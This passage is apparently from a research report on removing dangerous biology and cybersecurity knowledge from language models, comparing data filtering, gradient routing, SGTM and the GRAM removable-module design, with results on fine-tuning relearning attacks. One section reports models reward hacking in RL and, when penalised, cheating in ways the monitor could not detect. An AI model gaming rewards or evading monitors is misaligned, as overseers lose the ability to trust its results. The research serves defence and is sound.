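Researchers often judge other removal methods by how close they come to filtering, because a filtered model has no hidden copy of the knowledge for an attacker to recover. But a later experiment on medical data found that filtering is not the best possible defence.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of those documents, making it worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The last column shows how much the loss on biology questions rose compared with the unfiltered model, and lower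 is better.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Rise in biology loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

A hundred thousand tokens is far fewer than the 305 million in the biothreat study, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and layout, whereas the biothreat questions require particular facts. How durable filtering looks therefore depends a lot on how the tester defines recovery.

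O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on biothreat papers rewritten with false information. This didn't work and often raised their scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the style of biology to guess better.

Filtering depends on good labels. If the filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it, and if it discards a harmless one, the model loses something useful. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious and then training a larger model, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

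Roland and colleagues tested the case where half the training data had no labels and the filter treated that half as harmless. The filtered models did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. GRAM, their model with removable modules, did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

The other drawback is that each combination of abilities needs a separate training run. Roland and colleagues compared five combinations, which took five full runs. Offering customers any mixture of three sensitive subjects would take eight runs.

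Few companies would want to train a large model eight times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some idea of the expense. The company pretrained Beam, an open-weight coding model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as each model in the biothreat study was trained on. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 processors.

A cheaper option is to train one filtered model and teach a copy of it the missing material for approved customers. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. The developer would still have to run a separate model for each group of customers.

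### Why cyber material is harder to filter

Biothreat knowledge is well suited to filtering because much of it appears in papers that are clearly about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which don't depend on any particular facts.

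Some cyber knowledge, such as a technique for escaping a browser's sandbox, may appear in only a few conference papers and blog posts. But much of what an attacker needs to know is spread across source code, bug reports, manuals and patches, all of which a coding model needs in its training data.

The image program described earlier reserves too little memory for very large images. Its developers might fix this with a two-line patch, titled "Reject oversized images", that checks the dimensions first. The patch doesn't mention security, so a filter would probably keep it. But anyone who compares the code before and after the patch can see where the flaw was. Removing every patch like this would also remove the examples that teach a model to write safe code.

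The bug report is just as hard to filter. If someone has added a paragraph on how to take control of the program, token filtering could remove only that paragraph. But it can't remove much of the crash log or the discussion of what went wrong without losing material that a coding model needs for debugging.

Even filtering by vocabulary is difficult, because "injection", "overflow" and "privilege" are everyday programming words. A term list like the one in the biothreat study would send a large part of any coding corpus to the classifier. The standard benchmark, WMDP-Cyber, also includes ordinary material. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* lists some of its harmless questions, including one about running shell jobs in the background. A filter aimed at everything the benchmark covers would remove pages from basic Linux manuals.

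Pages that are openly about security are much easier to find. *RedSage* (2026) collected such pages to train a language model for security work, rather than to filter them out. It searched FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. Removing near-duplicates left a mixed corpus of 46.8 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the original. A developer could probably leave out that much web text without much harm to a general model, but the code, patches and bug reports would still be in the training data.

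Rathi and Radford describe a general problem with filtering. Their classifier looks for text *about* the unwanted subject, but a developer wants to remove text that makes the model *better at* it. Their results suggest that the two mostly overlap in medicine. They probably overlap much less in cyber, since a large collection of well-written C programs may make a model better at attacks even though the programs are about many other things.

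An attacker could also restore missing cyber material more easily than missing biological material. O'Brien and colleagues relied on dangerous biological data being hard to assemble, but security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of the flaws they find, often with working code. Anyone can collect these accounts for fine-tuning or paste one into a prompt.

No published study appears to have removed attack material from a full coding corpus and then tested whether the model could still find and exploit flaws. The closest work is the filtered models that Roland and colleagues trained for comparison with GRAM. They defined cybersecurity as arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, which made up 0.25% of the training data for the models with 800 million weights. The filtered models' training data excluded these papers but included 2.4 billion tokens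 of ordinary source code, sixty times as many tokens as the papers contained.

Roland and colleagues also trained filtered models of several sizes, up to five billion weights, leaving out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on the missing subjects. They think this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn what is specific to a subject. This is encouraging, but they measured how well the models predicted text in each subject, using academic papers for cyber, and did not test whether the models could attack software.

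Some evidence suggests that cyber facts, at least, are no harder to remove than biological ones. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) tests a different technique, which suppresses chosen subjects inside one model. On questions the model could answer beforehand, the technique worked about equally well for cyber and biology. Across all questions, it appeared to work much less well for cyber than for biology or chemistry, but the model had originally answered only 43.2% of the cyber questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for biology, so there was less cyber knowledge to suppress.

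If the same holds for filtering, a developer could expect to keep much factual security knowledge out of a model. That would make the model less useful for attacking old software through well-known flaws, but it would matter less for new ones. Most of the Linux kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit were previously unknown, so there was no description of them for a filter to remove. To prevent that kind of work, the developer would have to limit the skill itself. One way to try is to leave out practice instead of text, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Opus 5 without cyber tasks.

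## Training dangerous knowledge into weights that can be deleted

A model still learns from the dangerous documents that a filter misses, and filtering requires a separate model for each group of vetted customers. Gradient routing is meant to fix both problems by letting dangerous material change only a small part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Turner (2024), who supervised the project, explains the thinking behind it in a short talk, also titled *Gradient Routing*. Punishing a model for a skill can leave the skill in place and teach the model not to show it. Gradient routing instead allows the model to learn the skill: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

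### How gradient routing works

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, known as backpropagation. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus, until it has a gradient for every weight. This is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Ordinary training then updates every weight:

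new *w* = *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. Training on an exploit tutorial changes weights throughout the network in this way, and afterwards it is hard to tell which weights hold what the model learned from it.

Gradient routing adds a mask, *m*, which depends on both the weight and the kind of data, *d*:

new *w* = *w* − η · *m*(*w*, *d*) · ∂L/∂*w*

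A mask of 1 lets the example update the weight as usual, a mask of 0 blocks the update, and values in between make it smaller. If every mask is 1, the method is the same as ordinary training.

Cloud and colleagues defined the method more generally, with masks on the connections between steps of the network's calculation. If the result *v* of one step feeds into later results *u*, then:

routed ∂L/∂*v* = sum over *u* of α(*v*, *u*) · routed ∂L/∂*u* · ∂*u*/∂*v*

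The developer chooses the number α for each connection and each training example. Without α, this is the chain rule. Setting α to 0 cuts the connection in the backward pass, so weights earlier in the network also lose any signal that would have come through it. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model still uses the whole network to make its prediction. This matters a lot when some labels are missing.

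Cloud and colleagues added new neurons to some layers of a language model, trained the model from scratch while routing the forget data to those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on retain data repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

A model with two weights is enough to show what the mask does. The developer plans to keep weight *a* and delete weight *b*. For an input *x*, the model predicts (*a* + *b*)·*x*, and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is (prediction − target)·*x*. In every row of the table, both weights start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The exploit example has an input of 1 and a target of 2, and the ordinary code example has an input of 2 and a target of 3.

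| Training example | Mask on *a* | Mask on *b* | New *a* | New *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit, ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit, with routing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary code | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the exploit example the model predicts 1, which is too low, so ordinary training raises both weights. Routing raises only *b*, so setting *b* to zero afterwards removes everything the model learned from that example. But the code example also raises *b*, so the deletion also removes some of what the model learned about ordinary code.

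The same drawback appeared in the first language experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on simple children's stories and treated any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands as forget data, a fifth of the total. When every such story had a label, data filtering resisted relearning best, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for its general loss of quality. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model relearned from 64 forget stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

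### Why unlabelled material tends to follow

Gradient routing can beat filtering when labels are missing, even though an unlabelled tree story updates the whole network in the normal way. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Routing the labelled examples creates features in the chosen region that also help to predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

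Suppose labelled exploit examples have already raised *b* to 1.5 in the two-weight model, while *a* is still 0.5. The next example is an unlabelled exploit, with both masks at 1. The model predicts 2, which is exactly right, so the gradient is zero and neither weight changes. If the developer had switched *b* off for this example, the model would have predicted 0.5, and training would have raised *a* to 0.65, putting some exploit knowledge in the weight the developer intends to keep.

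Something similar happened with DEMix, an older method that Cloud and colleagues included in the tree-story test. DEMix gives each kind of data its own neurons and switches the others off. Unless every tree story was labelled, the model predicted tree stories slightly better after the tree neurons were deleted. The neurons for ordinary stories had been trained on all the unlabelled tree stories, and on far more text overall than the tree neurons.

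Absorption also seems to extend to unrouted material related to the routed data. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

They then tried virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. After deletion, repair and a relearning attack, the loss on virology text was 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general web text. It was still 0.171 higher when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the effect extended well beyond those words. This was a weak test of robustness, though, because the relearning attack used only two documents and the deletion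 had at first raised the loss on general text even more than on virology text.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves some neurons and at least one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in every layer. The developer sorts the training data into forget, retain and unlabelled groups. Only documents with a confident label go into the first two.

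| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget | Uses the whole network | Gradients for the kept weights set to zero | Deletable only |
| Retain | Deletable weights set to zero | Normal | Kept only |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | Normal | Both |

The rule for retain data addresses the drawback in the two-weight example. With *b* switched off, the model predicts 1 on the code example instead of 2. Training then raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves *b* unchanged. This trains *a* to work without *b*, as it must after *b* is deleted. Unlabelled data go through the whole network so that absorption can still happen.

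SGTM also calculates all the gradients normally before setting some of them to zero. The original version cut the signal partway through the backward pass, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the network, and it let forget data update some of the weights the developer meant to keep. In a later comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original version performed about as well by the end of training as a filtered model that was only 20% of the way through its own training.

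### Spanish stories and missing labels

In the first SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on about 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Even when every Spanish story was correctly labelled, they left three-quarters of the English stories unlabelled, because a developer is unlikely to have a confident label for every harmless document.

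They then hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. The filtered model trained on these as if they were harmless, and its Spanish improved quickly even when the filter missed only a few. SGTM was much less sensitive to missing labels. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's Spanish was almost as poor as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

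Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the kept weights learned from the missed stories, which they call leakage:

leakage = (forget tokens that give an ordinary model the same forget loss) ÷ (unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run)

For example, one SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the weights set aside for Spanish were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English data and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 0.7%. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

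Larger models leaked less across the four sizes tested, from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If the trend continues, SGTM will cope better with missed documents as models grow. Filtering might not improve in the same way, because research on data poisoning suggests the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model gets bigger.

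I would be cautious about extending this trend to cyber.

Spanish stories contain many words that never appear in English ones, so the network can easily activate the right region. But exploit code uses the same languages, functions and vocabulary as ordinary code, so the deletable region might absorb less of the exploit knowledge, or might absorb ordinary programming knowledge along with it.

To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each story would update each group of weights in a finished model, relative to the size of those weights, with no masks in place. Spanish stories updated the deletable weights much more strongly than English stories. The kept weights received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. That similarity is hard to reconcile with the low leakage, and the researchers suggest that the direction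 of an update matters as well as its size.

There is good evidence that routing works despite missing labels, and Roland and colleagues saw the same advantage in GRAM, the later and larger test of routing. The reason it works is less certain, because a later team didn't find the same strong separation when it looked at the size of updates in reinforcement learning.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

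The second experiment was more realistic because its label errors were real. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which scores whole articles, so an article labelled as medicine can still contain plenty of biology.

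They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows each method's compute penalty, which is how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 99% means the model did no better than an ordinary one trained with 1% of the computing power.

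| Method | Biology (to be removed) | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they spent the computing power saved on biology on more text about other subjects.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues also compared the models throughout training. At any given level of skill in the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than the filtered models. They found a similar pattern when they removed military history and warfare instead.

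But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to the neighbouring subjects. A developer looking only at the final models might well choose it. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering could look practical on these numbers. They argue for SGTM on the grounds that the largest commercial models learn more from each example, so they could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. For cyber, the neighbouring subjects would be systems programming and debugging, and a 38% penalty there would be a serious drawback in a coding model.

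The choice also depends on how good the labels are. In the bilingual experiment, filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM's advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. A classifier that catches nearly all the target documents can also flag many harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the biothreat classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

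### Relearning, and the version for vetted users

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

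The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. To undo SGTM, an attacker had to retrain the model on the equivalent of two-thirds of that amount, compared with about a tenth for RMU.

SGTM may have resisted the attack partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check, the team repeated the attack on filtered models whose training was stopped early, when the models' general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. However, SGTM's biology knowledge improved faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of it only superficially.

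In principle, one SGTM run gives a developer two models, a complete one for vetted customers and one with the region deleted for everyone else. In the main experiment, though, the complete model would have served vetted biologists poorly. It had a compute penalty of 85% on biology because training on the subject could update so few of its weights.

A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer instead of 64 and let training on biology update some of the shared weights. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. Developers therefore have to trade off strict separation against how well the model works for vetted users.

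Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and biology made up a larger share of the data than dangerous material probably would in practice. The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous ability such as WMDP, so the team measured only loss. A model with a high loss on biology text predicts such text badly, but it might still be able to do a dangerous task. The researchers also expect that, as with filtering, someone could supply the missing information in the prompt.

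### Routing reasoning and other abstract traits

Spanish and biology are subjects that a classifier can recognise in text. Some of the researchers behind gradient routing have a more ambitious aim, which they call selective modularity. They want to give chosen abilities and traits, which could include reasoning or honesty, their own parts of a network while the rest of it learns freely. A developer might then build a physics research assistant that reasons well but knows nothing about cybersecurity or human society.

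The first obstacle is labeling the training data. A program can easily find the token "California", but reasoning appears in proofs, bug reports and detective stories, usually without being mentioned. A classifier could score passages for how much reasoning they contain. But a bug report also teaches the model about memory, the C language and English prose, and routing the whole report would send all of that to the same region. Honesty is even harder to label, because whether a statement is honest depends partly on what the speaker believes.

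Abilities can also be entangled, so that learning one partly teaches another. Cloud and colleagues found this even with handwritten digits. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of the digits 0 to 4, and it could also reconstruct 5 to 9, which it had never seen. They trained another network that stored the two groups separately, but they had to add a penalty on its activations as well as route the gradients. Such penalties can make a model worse at its main task.

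Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could plausibly make this trade-off less severe. Absorption helps with missing labels, but the developer doesn't fully control what ends up in the deletable cyber region. If the region absorbed general skills such as code reading and debugging, deleting it would damage the model's programming. If those skills stayed in the rest of the network, the model could still find flaws like the one in the image program.

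Routing is also harder to add to a finished model, which has already organised much of what it knows. It works by controlling where a model first learns something, so most of the experiments trained models from scratch. Timing is also a problem for commercial models because they gain some skills later, through reinforcement learning.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing at this later stage to remove reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers added two sets of neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. Whenever a monitoring program detected cheating, training on that attempt changed only the deletable neurons.

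In one experiment, a model with eight billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles, and the monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising the model for the cheating that the monitor caught taught it to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated often during training, but almost all cheating of every kind disappeared once the deletable weights were deleted. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

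This is the most encouraging result so far for routing something more abstract than a subject. The method also worked in a fine-tuning experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, though with only one training run per method. But models trained this way often did worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties, possibly because some of the useful skill had ended up in the deleted neurons. Ward and colleagues also failed to find strongly separated updates, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

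Removing a tendency to cheat is also different from removing the ability to cheat. For cyber, the developer needs to remove the ability to carry out attacks, which probably shares far more with the rest of the model than a tendency does. None of these experiments tried to route reasoning itself, or to separate the reasoning used in an attack from that used in ordinary programming.

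## GRAM: one model with a removable cybersecurity module

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) applies gradient routing to cybersecurity. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published the results in July 2026. Roland and colleagues wanted one training run to produce a model that a developer could reconfigure for different customers, and they wanted each configuration to perform like a separate model trained on filtered data. A GRAM model that meets this goal would still have whatever abilities a filtered model has.

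### How the modules learn

GRAM starts from a transformer, the standard design for language models. In each layer, a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. Roland and colleagues keep the usual MLP, which they call the core, and add a small module of extra neurons beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer adds the outputs together:

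output = core(*x*) + *m*₁·virology(*x*) + *m*₂·cyber(*x*) + *m*₃·nuclear(*x*) + *m*₄·Lisp(*x*)

Here *x* is the MLP's input, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the team's main model, each of the 24 layers had 6,400 neurons in the core and 640 in each module. Each module had 49.2 million weights in total, in a model of about 800 million.

In GRAM, the subject label on each batch of text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on at deployment. GRAM has no router, the small trained component that many large models use to pick which groups of neurons, called experts, process each token. The table shows the rules for the main model.

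| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General text and code | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Every part that is on |
| Cybersecurity papers | The core and the cyber module | The cyber module always, the core half the time |

Attention and all the other shared weights follow the same rule as the core.

Cybersecurity papers are mostly ordinary English, which the core helps to predict. The cyber module only has to learn the rest, so it can be small. In the main experiment, the core also learned from about half of the cybersecurity batches, although Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing the core as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. More learning in the core makes the complete model better at cybersecurity, but it also means that more cybersecurity knowledge remains after the developer deletes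 the module.

GRAM occasionally switches on a random module while training on general text, so that the core and the modules learn to work together. A vetted customer will have the cyber module switched on even when asking about cookery or Python, and a module trained only on cybersecurity papers would add unhelpful output to those answers. If modules are switched on too often during general training, though, the core starts to depend on them and gets worse when they are removed.

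A company that runs the model on its own servers can set *m* to 0 for most customers and 1 for vetted ones. If it publishes the weights, it can delete the module first. Roland and colleagues also tried values of *m* between 0 and 1. As *m* rose, the model's performance on the module's subject improved steadily, while its performance on general text stayed flat. A developer could therefore also grant partial access.

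### Compute ratio

A rise of 0.1 in loss might be trivial in one subject and large in another, so the researchers compared subjects using the compute ratio. This is the fraction of the all-data model's training run at which that model first reached the other model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good at predicting text in the subject. An ideal GRAM model would score at least 1 on subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 on those the developer wants to remove.

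To calculate it, they measured the all-data model's loss about 100 times during training and fitted a curve for each subject:

L(*s*) = A·(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

compute ratio = (step at which the curve reaches the tested model's loss) ÷ (step at which it reaches the all-data model's final loss)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and A, *s*₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The curve always falls as *s* increases, so a model that outperforms the all-data model gets a ratio above 1.

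Suppose the all-data model finished its 20,000 training steps with a loss of 2.50 on cybersecurity papers, and a GRAM model with its cyber module deleted has a loss of 2.68 on the same papers. If the fitted curve has α = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, the compute ratio is (2.50 ÷ 2.68)¹⁰, or about 0.50, because the all-data model reached a loss of 2.68 at roughly step 10,000, halfway through its training.

In this invented example, losing half a training run leaves a loss gap of 0.18, which means that the weaker model typically gives the correct token about 84% of the probability that the stronger one does. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a modest difference in prediction can produce a large difference in compute ratio.

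### Deleting story topics

The first experiment used Simple Stories, a collection of two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics its own module and treated the other 44 as general data. They trained a GRAM model with 26 million weights and compared it with five filtered models of about the same size. One filtered model trained only on the general stories, and the other four each trained on those stories plus one of the four topics.

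The table shows compute ratios for the four topics. The first two columns are for models without any of these topics, and the last is for GRAM with that topic's module on.

| Topic | Filtered model | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, topic's module on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

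GRAM closely matched filtering on every topic. One prompt began with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

But the amount of removal varied a lot. Switching off the module for bygone eras made almost no difference, and neither did filtering those stories out of the training data, presumably because the other stories had taught the model nearly everything it needed to predict stories about bygone eras. The same could happen with cyber, because ordinary code and technical writing might teach a model nearly everything it needs to predict cybersecurity text.

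The researchers also used the stories to test the training rules. When the core never learned from the four special topics, the average ratio was 0.88 for topics they kept and 0.69 for topics they removed. When the core always learned from them, both ratios rose, to 1.04 and 0.89, which is the same trade-off as in SGTM.

Turning on a random module for some batches of general text also helped. Without this, the ratio for general stories was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on. With a random module on for a moderate share of general batches, both ratios were about 0.93. When a random module was on for every general batch, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79.

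When GRAM was given more modules, going from four special topics to 20, its performance on general stories stayed roughly constant, but removal became slightly less effective as each topic's share of the training text shrank.

### Four dual-use subjects in one model

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues used realistic data to train models with 800 million weights. The general data contained 16 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages, along with source code and some scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They included ordinary scientific papers in the general data so that the model would learn how papers are laid out without help from the dual-use modules.

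They compared GRAM with filtering and two cheaper methods. The first was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. LoRA freezes each large table of weights, W, and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

adapted W = W + B·A

In a model of this size, an MLP table of 1,600 by 6,400 has 10.24 million weights. An adapter with B at 1,600 by 128 and A at 128 by 6,400 has a tenth as many. The researchers trained a base model on general data alone and then trained a separate adapter for each dual-use subject. Removing an adapter returns the model to the filtered base.

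The second was MaxEnt, an unlearning method for models that are already trained. It trains the model to spread its predictions on the forget data as evenly as possible over all tokens, while keeping its predictions on the retain data accurate.

The table gives average compute ratios for five configurations, one with all dual-use subjects removed and four that each keep one of them. The last column gives the ratios after the half-million-token relearning test described earlier, which allowed up to 200 passes over the same text.

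| Method | General data | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most cybersecurity skill, but relearning restored almost all of it. Researchers found the same weakness in RMU and other unlearning methods. GRAM regained far less than MaxEnt, but nearly twice as much as filtering or LoRA. A plausible reason is that GRAM's core trained on some of the dual-use text.

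GRAM beat filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues think learning about several dual-use subjects helped with each one. GRAM also sampled dual-use text at three or four times its share of the data, which could explain some of the lead.

GRAM's ratio of 0.97 on the subjects it kept compares well with the equivalent ratio of 0.15 for SGTM's complete model on biology, though the two experiments used different data and models.

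LoRA did at least as well as GRAM on most of these measures, and it is an established technique that developers can apply after pretraining. In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Roland and colleagues had claimed that an earlier version of their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the July paper, they present the two as roughly equal in the main test and base the case for GRAM on two other experiments, on combining modules and on missing labels. They also point out that LoRA suited their small amount of dual-use data but may lack the capacity to learn from much more.

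### How much cybersecurity the module removed

Results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Roland and colleagues give separate figures for two configurations, one with only the virology module on and one with all four modules on.

| Subject | GRAM, virology only | LoRA, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
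| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

GRAM removed cybersecurity the least of the three subjects removed in the first column. Without the cyber module, the model predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the all-data model did 76% of the way through its training. The removal of Lisp was nearly complete, which pulls the average for the three down to 0.49 and makes the removal of cybersecurity look much stronger than it was.

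The LoRA column helps explain this. With only its virology adapter on, no active part of the LoRA model had trained on the cybersecurity papers, yet its ratio was still 0.72, so everything it could predict about those papers came from the rest of its training data. GRAM's 0.76 is only slightly higher, so the module did confine most of what the model learned from the papers themselves, but the papers added fairly little to what the model could learn elsewhere.

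Lisp is probably easy to remove because it looks like almost nothing else. Its programs consist of nested brackets, and a model not trained on Lisp has little basis for predicting where the brackets go or interpreting the words inside them. Security papers, by contrast, are in ordinary academic English and discuss protocols, processors and programs that also come up in web pages and code.

These figures don't show how much the cyber and Lisp modules overlap. Measuring that would require separate results with only one of the two switched on, but Roland and colleagues average those results with the other configurations. They also report general performance as a single figure for web pages, code and papers. The side effect a developer would worry about most is a loss of programming ability when the cyber module is removed. A small loss could be hard to see in that figure, because only about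 15% of the general training data was code.

### Sixteen configurations from one run

A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off separately, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. For example, a security firm could have a model with only the cyber module on, and a hospital laboratory could have one with only the virology module on. Providing all 16 configurations through filtering would require 16 training runs.

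LoRA adapters interfered with one another. With all four on, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.76 for general data and from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology. GRAM did much better, even though it had never trained with more than one module on at a time. This surprised the researchers, who don't have a clear explanation for it.

GRAM's ratio for general data was 0.90 with all four modules on, compared with 0.96 with one. A customer with every permission would therefore get a slightly worse general model than a customer with only one. The researchers report results for six of the sixteen configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four. Configurations with two or three modules would probably fall in between.

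### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the main experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights, using proportionately more training data for larger models. They reported results for the configuration that keeps only virology. The last column of the table, calculated from their data sizes, shows how much of the original text on each removed subject the simulated attacker could use for relearning.

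| Model size | Filtering, subjects removed | GRAM, subjects removed | GRAM, after relearning | Attacker's share of the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and removal got stronger as the models grew. The researchers didn't publish separate cybersecurity figures for the other sizes, but some of the improvement must have come from subjects other than Lisp, because the ratio for Lisp was already 0.07 at 800 million weights and couldn't fall much further. For the three-subject average to reach 0.42, the average for cybersecurity and nuclear physics must have dropped from about 0.7 to about 0.6. That is a real improvement, but it rests on a single training run at the largest size.

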